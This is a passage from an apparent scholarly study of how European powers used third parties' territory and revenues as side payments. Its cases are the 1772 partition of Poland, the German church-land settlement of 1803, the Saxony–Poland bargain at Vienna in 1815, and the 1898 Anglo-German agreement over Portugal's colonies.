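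Frederick also had to manage what each court believed about the other. In April 1771 Austria told him that it would leave the occupied districts if Russia and Prussia withdrew their troops from Poland. Frederick saw that this answer would strengthen Panin's position, so he told Solms that Austria was evidently determined to stay. He also hinted to the Austrian envoy, Gottfried van Swieten, that he and Russia had already agreed on a partition, which they had not. In Fearon's theory, governments that misrepresent their intentions make war more likely. Here misrepresentation helped to produce an agreement, because each court was more willing to take land once it believed that the others would.

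### The Ottomans' attempt to buy protection

The Ottomans also had land to lose, and they had money. On the night of 6 July 1771 they signed a treaty in which Austria promised to recover the territory Russia had conquered, by negotiation or by force, in return for 11.25 million florins and part of Wallachia. This resembles T's offer to pay A to fight R in the earlier worked example.

The Ottomans sent about two million florins that month. Kaunitz kept the money but did not ratify the treaty, because that would make it easier to abandon. By January 1772 Austria was telling Russia that it would accept enlargements at Poland's expense, and was also considering a share of the Ottoman provinces. A few years later it annexed Bukovina, a part of Moldavia. The Ottomans had paid the first instalment before Austria did anything, and no one could enforce Austria's promise.

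Austria's threat of war was also weaker than it looked. In September 1771 Maria Theresa told the Prussian envoy in Vienna that she wanted a peaceful solution and would not go to war without consulting Frederick. Kaunitz complained that she had destroyed three years of work. The next month Joseph wrote to his brother that Frederick could conquer Bohemia and Moravia with 20,000 men and no battle, because Austria could not supply an army there.

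Frederick concluded that Austria would settle. He told Van Swieten that he could not allow anyone to attack his ally with impunity, enlarged his cavalry and sent Catherine a plan for partitioning Poland. But Russia was exhausted too, and on 6 December 1771 Catherine wrote to him that she was giving up her claims to Moldavia and Wallachia.

### Austria's demands, in order of preference

Once Kaunitz accepted that there would be a partition, he ranked what Austria should ask for. His first choice was the county of Glatz and part of Silesia, both Prussian. His second was Belgrade and part of Bosnia, both Ottoman. His third was Ansbach and Bayreuth, two German principalities that Frederick's family stood to inherit, and his fourth was Wallachia. Polish land came last, in case nothing better was available.

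Van Swieten took the list to Frederick on 4 February 1772 and offered him Austria's entire share of Poland in exchange for Glatz and Silesia. Frederick made him repeat the offer, then said that his gout was in his feet and that such a proposal would suit him only if it were in his head. He added that they were discussing Poland, not his own states.

| Date | Who proposed it | Whose land would change hands | What happened |
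|---|---|---|---|
| December 1768 | Kaunitz | Prussia's (Silesia) and Poland's | Maria Theresa refused to pursue it |
| February 1769 | Frederick, as "Lynar" | Poland's | Panin preferred a war on the Ottomans |
| March 1769 | Choiseul | Poland's | Frederick used it to raise his price |
| April 1771 | Panin | The Ottomans' (Moldavia and Wallachia, for Austria) | Austria did not take it up |
| February 1772 | Kaunitz | Prussia's (Glatz and Silesia) | Frederick refused |
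| March 1772 | Panin | The Ottomans' (Belgrade, parts of Bosnia and Serbia) as well as Poland's | Kaunitz chose to take Polish land first |
| August 1772 | All three powers | Poland's | Signed |

Both plans that required Frederick to give up Silesia failed, but so did several that required nothing from any of the three powers, including Frederick's own plan of 1769. Using a third party's land made a settlement possible but did not guarantee one, and the powers still had to agree on whose land to take.

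Prussia, Russia and Austria settled on Poland partly because Frederick insisted on it. He wrote to Solms that if Austria took Ottoman land and left Poland alone, the Poles would direct all their hatred at Prussia and Russia and look to Austria as their protector. Austria had to take a share of Poland so that it could not protect the Poles later. The theory leaves open how rivals hold each other to a bargain that no court can enforce. Sharing Poland helped because a power that had taken part of it was in a poor position to defend the rest, and all three already had troops there.

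The partition also stopped the kind of instability Aivazian and Callen described, in which any two parties can do better by leaving out the third. Panin had invited Austria to take the Principalities and had blamed the partition scheme on Frederick. In October 1771 Kaunitz offered Russia a settlement that would have left Frederick with nothing, and insisted that the conversation stay secret. Including all three powers in the partition removed much of the reason for such deals.

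Maria Theresa held out the longest. She once proposed that Austria take Polish land and give the Poles Moldavia and Wallachia, which she described as unhealthy and wasted. In a letter printed in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The Division of Poland, 1772, 1793, 1795*, she explained why she finally gave way. She wrote that the Ottomans had brought one disaster after another on Austria, that there was famine and disease at home, that France and England would not help, and that refusal might leave Austria alone against Russia and Prussia. She called the partition a blot on her whole reign.

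### Three unequal shares

On 19 February 1772 Maria Theresa and Joseph signed a declaration that the three shares should be "perfectly equal". Frederick signed it on 28 February and Catherine on 5 March. They did not define "equal", and the shares in the treaty of 5 August 1772 were not equal on any obvious measure.

| Power | Area (km²) | Share of the area taken | Inhabitants | Share of the people | People per km² |
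|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 92,000 | 44% | 1,300,000 | 29% | 14 |
| Austria | 83,000 | 39% | 2,650,000 | 58% | 32 |
| Prussia | 36,000 | 17% | 580,000 | 13% | 16 |

Russia's share was the largest in area but the least valuable economically. Austria received more people than Russia and Prussia combined, and the salt mines at Wieliczka and Bochnia. Prussia's share was the smallest, but it joined Pomerania to East Prussia, cut Poland off from the sea and gave Frederick control of more than 80% of Poland's foreign trade. In his memoirs, Frederick singled out the land link, the defence of East Prussia and the tolls on the Vistula.

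One reason for the difference is that the three powers wanted different things. Frederick had wanted one particular province for forty years, and a larger area elsewhere would not have been worth as much to him. He gave up Danzig, which Russia would not let him have, because he expected that whoever held the Vistula would eventually get the town. Prussia annexed it in 1793. The powers had also not agreed on a common measure of value, such as the number of inhabitants, which German negotiators would use a generation later, so each could argue from whichever measure suited it.

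When Austria claimed Lemberg and the salt mines, Frederick told Van Swieten that Austria had a good appetite. Panin replied that the shares could not match exactly in size, fertility, population and "political value", and that Austria's was far better than the others. He described Prussia's share as sandy and uncultivated and Russia's as woods, marshes and sand. He said the mines were the Polish king's only sure source of income.

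Austria won this argument by occupying Lemberg and the mines before anyone could object. Joseph gave the order on 25 May 1772, and Austria kept both. Russia may also have minded less than Panin's complaints suggest, because it meant to go on controlling what was left of Poland. The land it annexed was therefore only part of what it gained.

### How the Sejm came to ratify

Poland lost about a third of its people and nearly a third of its land. The three powers then demanded that its king and its parliament, the Sejm, approve the loss. King Stanisław August delayed calling the Sejm and appealed to western Europe for help, but no government helped him. Otto von Stackelberg, the Russian ambassador, threatened to destroy Warsaw if the senators refused. The occupying powers also threatened executions, the confiscation of estates and the loss of more territory.

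Many local assemblies refused to elect deputies, and fewer than half of the usual number came to the Sejm. Any one of them could still have stopped the treaty, because the *liberum veto* allowed a single deputy to break up the session. Adam Poniński, a nobleman in Russia's pay, avoided this by turning the session into a confederated Sejm, which decided by majority. Tadeusz Rejtan and a few other deputies tried and failed to prevent the change. The Sejm handed the matter to a committee of thirty, which signed the treaty of cession on 18 September 1773. German History in Documents and Images' *The Partitions of Poland, 1772-1795* gives 30 September as the date of the Sejm's ratification.

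Poland had one of the strongest formal vetoes in Europe, but it was useless against three armies and a change in the rules of procedure. The powers already held the land, so ratification mainly gave them a document in which Poland renounced its claims.

### Did the powers need Polish land to keep the peace?

Dukwicz (2011), in *The Internal Situation in the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth (1769–1771)*, argues that Catherine decided on partition in St Petersburg because Russia was losing control of Poland. The decision came out of a policy that took shape between April and November 1770, and Dukwicz thinks historians have overrated Prussia's part in it. Her argument, based mainly on published Russian and Prussian diplomatic correspondence, gives reasons to doubt that the partition can be fully explained as a direct exchange in which Russia gave up the Principalities, received Polish land for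 them, and so avoided a war with Austria.

Dukwicz attributes the trouble less to the Confederation of Bar than to the king and his uncles, the Czartoryski family. They would not co-operate with Russia unless it partly withdrew its guarantee of the political system and made concessions over the rights of religious minorities. The Russian ambassador, Mikhail Volkonsky, tried to organise a rival pro-Russian party but could not find enough members. Russia considered deposing the king, and in June 1770 it ordered its troops to ravage its opponents' estates, but the Czartoryskis did not give in. In October Russia told Prussia that it was ready to drop its 1768 guarantee of Poland's territory. Dukwicz calls the partition a punishment for the king's attempt to loosen Russian control.

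Dukwicz acknowledges that there is no direct proof that Catherine made the decision in 1770. The evidence is a change in what Russian officials wrote about, along with events that fit that date. Panin was still resisting in the spring of 1771 and still offering Austria the Principalities that summer, which is some evidence against so early a date. But he may have been arguing against a decision Catherine had already made. Dukwicz points to a March 1771 dispatch from Solms in which Panin accepted that Prussia would annex Polish land.

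If she is right, the side-payment account should start with Russia offering an asset whose value to it was falling, rather than with Frederick persuading a reluctant Russia to give up one it valued highly. Poland was a Russian protectorate, so part of what Prussia and Austria received was influence that Russia would otherwise have kept. The side payment therefore came partly from Russia's own assets, and Russia had less to lose by making it as its hold on Poland weakened.

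Dukwicz still takes the quarrel among the powers into account. She writes that the Ottoman war and the growing closeness between Austria and Prussia created a situation in which settling Poland's affairs would ease the tension among all three powers. Russia's difficulties in Poland can explain why it was willing to give up Polish land, but not why Austria, which had caused none of them, received more than half of the people in the annexed territory. Explaining Austria's share still requires its opposition to Russian gains and the rule that no power should grow unless its neighbours did.

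The Principalities may not have mattered much to anyone. By January 1771 Catherine was willing to see them independent instead of Russian. Panin twice offered them to Austria, and Maria Theresa thought them hardly worth having. But she also said that she would not let Russia rule them, so Austria could threaten war over land it did not want. In August 1771, after talking to Van Swieten, Frederick told Henry that he expected war early the next year.

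Still, if Russia valued the Principalities so little, it should have given them up for little compensation, or perhaps none. Catherine renounced them when her army was short of men and money, and by then Frederick had good reason to think Austria would not fight. A Russian promise to stay off the Danube might have been enough to keep the peace. Instead, the three powers took 211,000 square kilometres of Polish territory, far more than seems necessary to prevent that war.

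Compensation in the old diplomatic sense accounts for much of the difference. Austria's occupation of Zips gave Frederick a reason to claim Polish Prussia, and the gains that Prussia and Russia planned gave Austria a reason to claim Galicia, the region around Lemberg. Each power justified its claim by another's claim on Poland, and by the end the Principalities had little to do with the size of the shares. If the rivals had been able to pay each other in cash, they might have settled the Danube question more cheaply. But this probably would not have saved Poland, because Frederick, who had thought Polish Prussia worth a large sum, found that he could get it without paying, by searching his archives for a claim.

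## German church lands and the counting of inhabitants, 1801–1815

The powers that partitioned Poland in 1772 agreed that their shares should be equal but never agreed on how to measure them. A generation later, diplomats needed a measure to divide the lands of more than a hundred small German states among dozens of claimants. They used yearly income in 1803 and the number of inhabitants in 1814 and 1815, which let them exchange one territory for another almost like money.

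### Church land in exchange for the left bank of the Rhine

By the end of 1794, French armies held the land west of the Rhine. This land was part of the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of nearly 300 German states under an elected emperor. France wanted to annex it by treaty, with the agreement of the rulers who had lost territory there. Several of these rulers had most of their territory east of the river and could still fight, so France offered to compensate them with other people's land on the east bank. Most of that land belonged to Catholic bishops and abbots, who governed parts of the Empire as princes and could do little to defend them.

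France first made these offers in secret. In August 1796 it promised Prussia the bishopric of Münster and made similar promises to Baden and Württemberg. In 1797 it gave Austria Dalmatia and Venice, which had been an independent republic until that spring, in return for Belgium and Lombardy.

The Treaty of Lunéville, which France and Austria signed on 9 February 1801, turned these promises into a general rule. Emperor Francis II gave up the left bank of the Rhine on the Empire's behalf. Under Article 7, the Empire had to compensate "the hereditary Princes who shall be dispossessed" with an indemnity "taken from the whole of the empire". Bishops and abbots were elected, so the article gave them no claim to compensation, although many had also lost land to France. Their remaining lands east of the river became the main source of payment. In the earlier worked example, France corresponds to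 R, the hereditary princes to A and the bishops to T.

Defenders of the church states objected that in earlier treaties each ruler had borne his own losses. If there had to be compensation, they argued, no ruler should receive more than he had lost, and every state in the Empire should contribute. Their opponents replied that France insisted on compensation, that the Empire needed peace, and that a state may sacrifice a part of itself to save the rest. This argument could justify replacing what the princes had lost but not giving them more, yet most of the larger states did receive more than they had lost.

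### Who set the rates in 1803

The Imperial Diet, the Empire's assembly, gave the task to an eight-member committee, but France and Russia made the main decisions. They agreed in October 1801 to mediate jointly, and Talleyrand, the French foreign minister, made separate deals with the princes in Paris. He had a general plan ready in June 1802, two months before the committee first met. France wanted stronger states in southern Germany, between itself and Austria. Tsar Alexander I wanted to help his relatives, since his mother came from the ruling house of Württemberg and his wife from that of Baden. Austria took no part in the discussions, and its envoy in Paris first learned of the plan from a newspaper.

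The mediators measured losses by income, not by area or population. Even so, the larger states gained far more than they had lost. The figures below are rounded. By another estimate, Baden gained more than seven times as much land as it lost.

| State | Land lost (km²) | Land gained (km²) | People lost | People gained | People gained per person lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia | 2,000 | 12,000 | 140,000 | 600,000 | 4.3 |
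| Bavaria | 10,000 | 14,000 | 600,000 | 850,000 | 1.4 |
| Baden | 450 | 2,000 | 30,000 | 240,000 | 8.0 |
| Württemberg | 400 | 1,500 | 30,000 | 120,000 | 4.0 |

The church states that changed hands covered about 73,000 km² and had 2.36 million inhabitants. They brought in 12.72 million gulden a year, or about 5.4 gulden per inhabitant. At that average, Prussia's net gain of 460,000 inhabitants would have brought in about 2.5 million gulden a year, and Baden's net gain of 210,000 about 1.1 million.

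Hanover received the bishopric of Osnabrück although it had lost nothing, and Oldenburg received part of Münster in return for the income of one toll station. Only the minor princes and counts received no more than they had lost, and some received just an annuity. The Count of Metternich, whose son Klemens later represented Austria at the Congress of Vienna, was given the abbey of Ochsenhausen but had to pay 20,000 gulden a year to three other counts whose compensation was too small. One got 11,000, another 8,150 and the third 850.

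One count kept the whole abbey and all four claimants shared its value, which is how Fearon thought money could make disputes divisible. The mediators therefore knew how to settle claims with money, but they did so for weak claimants and gave strong ones land. The annuities came out of the income from church land, so they do not show that any of the powers had cash of its own to spare.

Claimants also bribed the people who set the rates. Paul Barras, a former leader of the French government, alleged in his memoirs that Talleyrand and his staff had collected 15 million francs. Barras had grievances against Talleyrand, but one of Talleyrand's letters alludes to payments of millions from Württemberg and from the cities of Hamburg, Bremen, Lübeck and Frankfurt.

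Those four were among the Empire's 51 self-governing free cities, which the princes also wanted. They were in T's position and had money. The final settlement abolished 45 free cities and spared six, including all four that had paid. Bribery may not be the main reason they survived, because most people had expected the largest and richest cities to survive anyway. Regensburg and Wetzlar were on the list of survivors in June 1802, but the mediators removed them a few months later because they needed land for the archbishop of Mainz, the only bishop to keep a state of his own.

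The plan became law through the Imperial Recess of 25 February 1803, which the emperor ratified in April. By then the larger states had taken territory. Prussia began occupying its share in August 1802, and Bavaria sent troops into Bamberg and Würzburg the same month. Bavaria also occupied Eichstätt, but had to leave after France and Austria agreed in December to give most of it to the emperor's family.

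In all, 112 states disappeared, and some of the rulers who received their land soon lost it. The Prince of Leiningen got a new principality in 1803 to replace the land France had taken from him. Baden absorbed it in 1806, when Napoleon encouraged his German allies to take over more than 100 small states.

### Saxony for Poland

The powers that had defeated Napoleon met at the Congress of Vienna from September 1814. Russia wanted most of the Duchy of Warsaw, a state Napoleon had made mainly out of Prussia's and Austria's shares of Poland. In 1813 Russia had promised to restore Prussia to the strength it had before Napoleon defeated it in 1806. If Russia kept the Duchy, Prussia would need land somewhere else, and Russia and Prussia agreed that Prussia should have Saxony. The king of Saxony, Frederick Augustus, had been Napoleon's ally and was now a prisoner. He had also been Duke of Warsaw,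 so Russia was proposing to keep one of his states and compensate Prussia with the other.

Austria and Britain objected that this would make Russia and Prussia too strong. In November the Russian commander in Saxony handed its administration to the Prussians, Austria moved troops into Galicia, and Prussia threatened to take Saxony by force if the Congress did not grant it.

Alexander suggested giving Frederick Augustus several hundred thousand "souls" on the left bank of the Rhine in place of his kingdom of Saxony. Talleyrand, who now represented the restored French king Louis XVIII, wrote to him that Frederick Augustus would never consent, and that giving Saxony to Prussia would weaken Austria and destroy the balance of power in Germany. Moving the king to the Rhine might compensate him in people, but Saxony would still lie on Austria's border.

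### The committee that counted inhabitants

In late December 1814, at the suggestion of Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, the powers set up a statistical committee to establish how many people lived in the territories they had taken from Napoleon and his allies. Talleyrand told Louis XVIII that by joining the committee the Prussians had made their claim to Saxony depend on its results, which would probably favour Saxony.

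Suppose, with invented numbers, that Prussia is owed three million inhabitants and Saxony has two million. If Prussia claims Saxony itself, the other powers can only grant or refuse the claim. If it claims three million people instead, they can offer 800,000 Saxons and 2.2 million people in western Germany and Poland. Prussia then has no grounds to complain about the total, and Saxony survives with 1.2 million inhabitants. Counting inhabitants turned the dispute over who should have Saxony into one about how many people to take from each place.

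Talleyrand objected that the committee should consider the kind of population as well as its size, because a Polish peasant with no land or capital was worth less economically than an inhabitant of the Rhineland. If 100,000 people in one province bring in 8 gulden each per year and 100,000 in another bring in 3, the provinces are equal by head count, but the first yields 800,000 gulden a year and the second 300,000. The income measure of 1803 would have captured this difference.

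His objection also served French interests. If Rhinelanders had counted for more than Poles, the land Prussia was to receive in western Germany would have used up more of its claim. But the committee counted everyone equally. Negotiators could check population figures against tax rolls and censuses, but they would have disagreed about how many Poles equalled a Rhinelander. The powers had argued in this way over their Polish shares in 1772.

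Talleyrand had raised a different problem in a letter to Metternich on 19 December. He cited Montesquieu's comparison of Athens at two points in its history. It had 20,000 citizens when it defended Greece against the Persians, and the same number when Demetrius of Phalerum counted them "as slaves are reckoned in a market", but by then the Athenians had lost their freedom and their power with it. A count of inhabitants therefore may not measure even what a ruler wants from a territory, if its people's contribution depends on who governs them and whether they accept that rule.

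### The alliance of 3 January 1815

The count of inhabitants gave the powers a way to divide the land, but Prussia still had to accept less than the whole of Saxony. On 3 January 1815 Britain, Austria and France signed a secret defensive alliance against Russia and Prussia, although the treaty named neither. Each ally promised 150,000 men if one of them was attacked. Because Britain had a small army, it could hire foreign troops or pay £20 a year for each infantryman and £30 for each cavalryman it did not send. Payment for its full quota of 120,000 infantry and 30,000 cavalry would have been £3.3 million a year. The negotiators still met Prussia's claim with land and people rather than money.

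None of the allies expected to fight. Castlereagh had instructions to avoid a new war, and Talleyrand wrote three days after signing that he did not think the occasion would arise. Talleyrand wanted to end France's isolation, not gain territory, and he told Louis XVIII that the coalition against France was dissolved "for ever". The coalition re-formed within three months, after Napoleon returned from exile.

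In Fearon's terms, the alliance lowered what Russia and Prussia could expect from a war, which made them readier to accept a smaller share. How much it did so depends on when they learned of it. According to some accounts, the allies leaked the news on purpose and the Tsar gave way as a result. But Talleyrand asked for strict secrecy when he sent the treaty to Paris, and in mid-February a French official there wrote only that he thought a Russian diplomat might suspect something. The Tsar does seem to have known by then. Prussia joined the statistical committee before the treaty existed, so the alliance cannot explain that decision.

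### The final division

The powers settled the Polish and Saxon questions by February 1815. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Congress and Treaty of Vienna*, Russia received most of the Duchy of Warsaw, and Prussia received two fifths of Saxony together with Posen, Danzig and land in Westphalia and the Rhineland. The two fifths refers to Saxony's population. Prussia took nearly three fifths of its land, because the annexed north was more thinly populated, so each side could describe the result using the measure that suited it.

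According to German History in Documents and Images, Austria gave up Belgium and the Breisgau, a district on the upper Rhine, and recovered the rest of its former territories, including Lombardy, Venice and Tyrol. Russia returned some districts of eastern Galicia that it had taken from Austria in 1809. The powers could not agree who should have Cracow, so they made it a neutral free city under the protection of Austria, Prussia and Russia.

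Russia wanted a separate treaty for each of these bargains, but Britain insisted on combining them. The Final Act of June 1815 had 121 articles, and a power that wanted its own gains recognised had to accept everyone else's. This issue linkage gave each signatory a reason to defend the whole settlement. The negotiators limited the signatories to the eight powers that had signed the Treaty of Paris in 1814, and Spain refused to sign. If every court in Europe had signed, they would have had to exchange more than 1,600 ratifications.

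Castlereagh had also proposed that the powers promise to defend the settlement by force, but they never adopted the proposal. The Final Act was therefore no more enforceable than any other treaty, though it remained the basis of European diplomacy for nearly fifty years.

### What the currency needed, and whom it left out

Bargainers dividing territory need a unit of value they all accept, and the choice of unit changes who gains. In 1803 the free cities had about a tenth as much land as the church states but about a third as many people, so a prince who received cities did much better by population than by area. The unit also has to be hard to dispute, which is why a crude head count worked better at the Congress of Vienna than a more accurate measure would have.

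The bargainers also need to trust the count. In 1803 France and Russia did the calculations themselves and took sides, while Talleyrand accepted bribes. At Vienna the committee included members from the rival camps, which made its figures harder to dismiss.

Finally, someone must be able to hand over the assets. The bishops had few soldiers, and Saxony was occupied and its king captive, so the powers could hand over both the bishops' lands and Saxony. In 1803 the German rulers also gave themselves the right to close the monasteries in their own states and take their property, but Bavaria and others sold so much monastic land and so many buildings at once that prices fell, and they made much less than they had expected.

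Even with these arrangements, land was a poor substitute for money because it did not make utility fully transferable. A thousand Saxons were worth different amounts to Prussia, Saxony and Austria because each cared where those people lived. The powers could use the head count to offset their claims against each other on paper, but not to determine whether a transfer created or destroyed value overall.

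The count did not reflect the harm the transfer did to the inhabitants. In 1803 the new rulers had to pay the bishops they replaced between 20,000 and 60,000 gulden a year, and the bishops kept their titles. The rulers turned monks out of their monasteries, some without pensions, and moved nuns into convents that they meant to let die out. At Vienna, the powers decided not to restore the states that had disappeared, and left it to the rulers who had annexed them to provide any compensation. The former rulers had no international body to appeal to, and their former subjects had no claim to compensation.

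No one asked the inhabitants who they wanted to rule them. In the spring of 1815 about 16,000 Saxon soldiers were serving with the Prussian army in Belgium. On 1 and 2 May, on orders from Berlin, their commanders began separating the men who would remain Saxon from those whose homes were becoming Prussian. The soldiers refused to parade and cheered for Frederick Augustus and Napoleon, and a crowd of grenadiers drove the Prussian commander, Blücher, out of his headquarters. He had several of them shot and sent the rest home, six weeks before the Battle of Waterloo.

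## Portugal's colonial revenues, 1898: a payment that was never delivered

The powers that divided Poland and Saxony could deliver the land they promised one another because their armies already occupied it. Britain and Germany made a looser bargain over Portugal's colonies in August 1898. Neither held the territory, and Germany would gain only if Portugal borrowed and defaulted, or lost the colonies in some other way. Meanwhile, Germany was to keep out of Britain's quarrel with the Transvaal, a Boer republic in southern Africa. Germany did so but never received any territory under the agreement.

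### What Britain was buying

The Transvaal, a Boer republic, had no coast. In October 1899 the Foreign Office told the British government's lawyers that the Boer republics could reach the sea only through British territory or through Mozambique, a Portuguese colony. The route through Mozambique was a railway to the port of Lourenço Marques, now Maputo, on Delagoa Bay. In a war, whoever controlled the port could decide whether the Transvaal received arms.

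Britain claimed control of the Transvaal's foreign relations by treaty, but Germany encouraged the Boers to resist. The Foreign Office official Eyre Crowe (1907), in *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany*, wrote that Germany had promised the Transvaal money to buy the railway, and in 1895 had declared the republic's independence a German national interest. After an angry reaction in Britain, the German government gave up the idea of replacing British influence there. According to Crowe, it then demanded in return that Britain consent to Germany's taking certain Portuguese colonies if Portugal ever lost them.

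Crowe wanted to show that concessions to Germany only led to new demands, so he had a reason to make this look like extortion. But the Germans also thought of it as a price. *Anglo-German Negotiations Concerning the Future of the Portuguese Colonies, 1911–1914* (Langhorne, 1973) quotes a March 1913 letter in which Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, wrote that Germans felt Britain had "done [them] out of the price" for their attitude during the Boer War.

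Britain could have offered Germany something of its own. Germany wanted colonies more than cash, but Britain had territory to offer as well as money. In 1890 it had given Germany the North Sea island of Heligoland as part of a settlement over East Africa. In the earlier worked example, R offers T's land because it has no money. Britain had plenty of money and still offered Portugal's colonies, which was a smaller loss to Britain than giving up its own assets.

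### The loan and the customs houses

Portugal's finances made a default look likely. In 1892 it had cut interest payments on its foreign debt to a third of the amount due. It had also confiscated the Delagoa Bay railway from its British owners, and arbitrators in Switzerland were deciding how much compensation the owners should get. The press expected an award of £1.9 million, according to *A good deal of excitement has been caused in Berlin* (The Spectator, December 1899).

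In June 1898 Portugal discussed a loan with Britain, and when Germany learned of the talks it insisted on taking part. Arthur Balfour signed the agreement with Germany for Britain while Lord Salisbury, the prime minister and foreign secretary, was abroad. UK Parliament's *Agreement between the United Kingdom and Germany regarding concessions* dates the signature to 30 August and the ratification to 4 September.

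Britain and Germany signed a convention, a secret convention and a secret note. Under the first, if Portugal asked either of them for a loan and offered its colonial revenues as security, the other could lend part of the money. Britain's security would be customs revenue from part of Angola and from an area of Mozambique mostly south of the Zambezi. Germany's would be customs revenue from the rest of Angola, northern Mozambique and Portuguese Timor. If Portugal stopped paying, each lender would take over the customs houses in its own zone.

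The secret convention covered what would happen if Portugal lost the colonies altogether. Each government promised not to make claims in the other's zone, and both agreed to oppose any other power that tried to lend on the same security or take territory there. The people of Angola, Mozambique and Timor had no say in the agreement.

### How a claim on revenue differs from land

Revenue is easier to divide than land because lenders can make a loan any size and match it to the duties that particular ports collect. This gives them a common measure that the powers partitioning Poland lacked in 1772. But the payee receives something only if the debtor defaults.

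Suppose, with invented numbers, that Germany's zone would be worth 100 to Germany and that it loses 20 by standing aside over the Transvaal. If there is a 30% chance that Portugal will lose the colonies, Germany's claim to the zone is worth 30 and it gains 10 from the bargain. If the chance is 10%, the claim is worth 10 and Germany loses 10 overall. Germany breaks even at 20%.

The two sides do not have to agree on the chance that the payment will come due. If Germany puts it at 50% and Britain at 10%, Germany thinks the promise is worth half the full payment, while Britain thinks it will probably never have to hand anything over. In Fearon's theory, disagreement about the odds can prevent a settlement, but it can make a deal with a conditional payment easier, just as it can lead two people to bet on a horse.

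Britain could also reduce the value of Germany's claim after Germany had accepted it. Helping Portugal to stay solvent, or promising to defend its colonies, would make Germany less likely to collect. A payer who hands over land cannot reduce the value of the payment so easily afterwards.

A loan is also easier to deny than an annexation, because governments can describe it as help for a country in difficulty. The National Archives' catalogue gives the subject of *Initialled text of Secret Convention between Great Britain and Germany* (1913), a later revision of the agreement, as "financial assistance to Portugal". In December 1899 a Berlin newspaper printed what it claimed were the terms of the 1898 agreement. In its version, Portugal would sell the colonies outright and Germany would pay £1.25 million for its share. Its version did not mention Angola.

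In 1902 a British MP asked whether the government had made an agreement with Germany about Portuguese possessions in southern Africa, and whether it had told Portugal. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Cranborne, a Foreign Office minister, declined on 22 October to add to an answer his predecessor had given in 1900. This secrecy protected both governments from Portuguese complaints, but it also kept Germany from publicly accusing Britain of undermining the bargain.

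### Portugal's better offer

Portugal could block the payment by not asking for the loan, and it never asked. In March 1900 the Swiss arbitrators awarded the railway's owners about half of the £1.9 million the press had expected, which made it easier for Portugal to manage without a loan.

Portugal also had something that Britain wanted, the power to stop arms from reaching the Transvaal. In August 1899, with war approaching, Portuguese officials at Delagoa Bay stopped a shipment of 15,000 Mauser rifles for the Transvaal, according to United Press Association's *The Transvaal Tangle*. The Transvaal's president, Paul Kruger, protested that this broke a treaty. Portugal's minister in London, the Marquis de Soveral, was meanwhile working to renew the old alliance with Britain. Livermore (1998), in *The Anglo Portuguese Treaty of 1899*, gives him the main credit for the renewal.

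Salisbury and Soveral signed a secret declaration on 14 October 1899, three days after the war began. Portugal promised not to let arms through to the Transvaal and not to proclaim neutrality. The Foreign Office explained that neutrality would have restricted British warships in Portuguese ports. In return, Britain confirmed its old treaties with Portugal, including a 1661 promise to defend Portugal's colonies against its enemies.

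In the theory, the third party may try to buy off whoever wants its land, but Portugal went to Britain, the payer. Britain got part of what it had hoped to gain from the German bargain, a Transvaal without outside help, and did not have to give up German abstention to get it. Portugal's help was imperfect, though. According to an account quoted by the South African Military History Society, officials at Lourenço Marques were still lenient towards the Transvaal early in the war.

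Germany kept its side in much the same way, with some exceptions. Campbell's *The Neutrality of European Powers* records that on 19 October the German consul-general in Cape Town instructed German subjects to stay out of the conflict. But a state that promises to stand aside has to keep doing so, and it can ask for more at any time. Crowe reports that shortly before the war the Kaiser threatened to reconsider his position on the Transvaal unless Germany got its way in a dispute over Samoa. Britain agreed to give up its claims there, despite protests from its Australian colonies. Germany received this concession because Britain could give up its own claims without waiting for Portugal to go bankrupt.

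### The attempt to revise the bargain, 1912–1914

Britain reopened the subject at the end of 1911, when its relations with Germany were poor. Lewis Harcourt, the colonial secretary, began private talks with Richard von Kühlmann of the German embassy, and told him in April 1912 that they ought to use the "favourable atmosphere" while it lasted. Officials initialled a revised text on 13 August 1913 and again, in both languages, on 20 October.

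The revision gave Germany a larger zone in Angola and moved Britain's zone in Mozambique further north. A press cable in *Africa and the Nations* (1913), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *Dominion*, said that Germany would have a free hand in Angola's economy and a part in building a railway from the Angolan coast to the mines of Katanga. It also said, wrongly, that Germany would renounce all of Mozambique. Germany kept a zone in the north.

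The negotiators had agreed on the zones but not on publication. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, wanted to publish the new convention together with the agreements of 1898 and 1899. In December 1912 the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, wrote that Germany would accept publication only if the convention took effect at the same time. Portugal would then have learned of the plan too late to look for another way out.

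Jagow, Kiderlen's successor, raised a further objection in February 1914, writing that publishing the texts together would show the German public that Britain had "already rendered illusory" the 1898 agreement a year after signing it. Germany was now keeping Britain's secret because revealing it would embarrass the German government more than the British.

By March 1914 Grey no longer felt much urgency. He told the British ambassador in Berlin that co-operation during the recent Balkan wars had improved relations, so a friendly gesture over the colonies mattered less. Harcourt complained in April that Britain could not go on with two secret treaties, one signed and one initialled, without knowing which to follow in a crisis. Jagow was still writing to his ambassador about the matter on 27 July, eight days before Britain and Germany went to war. Stone, in *No Way to Treat an Ancient Ally*,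 writes that only the outbreak of war made these discussions void.

### Bad faith, or buying time?

Salisbury probably wanted to buy time. Francis Bertie, a British diplomat who had worked on the 1898 agreement, told Grey in 1912 that Salisbury had disliked it, had hoped to put the Germans off and had thought Balfour too ready to conclude it. Bertie added that the German ambassador in 1898 had retorted to Salisbury that the Cabinet would have made him sign. Soveral also remembered that Salisbury had been unwilling to sign. Both men were recalling events from more than a decade earlier, and Grey received their accounts while the subject was causing embarrassment.

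Some of Salisbury's colleagues may have wanted the agreement to succeed. *Joseph Chamberlain and Foreign Policy, 1895-1903* (Bray, 2015) describes how Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, hoped for a full alliance with Germany, although Bray thinks his enthusiasm faded earlier than historians usually allow. The government was so divided that it is hard to find a single British intention.

Britain also broke no explicit promise to Germany in October 1899. It had agreed how to share the colonies if Portugal lost them, but had never agreed to help bring about that loss. The guarantees it confirmed were more than two centuries old, so Germany could have known about them when it signed. Still, Britain was now promising to defend the colonies while keeping an agreement about who would get them, and it did not fully inform either Portugal or Germany.

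Grey's conduct in 1912 is harder to excuse. *The Anglo-German Negotiations over the Portuguese Colonies in Africa, 1911–1914* (Vincent-Smith, 1974) describes how he showed the German ambassador the Anglo-Portuguese treaties as they had stood in 1898, then assured him that Britain had not renewed the alliance since Edward VII came to the throne in 1901. The assurance was true but concealed the renewal of 1899.

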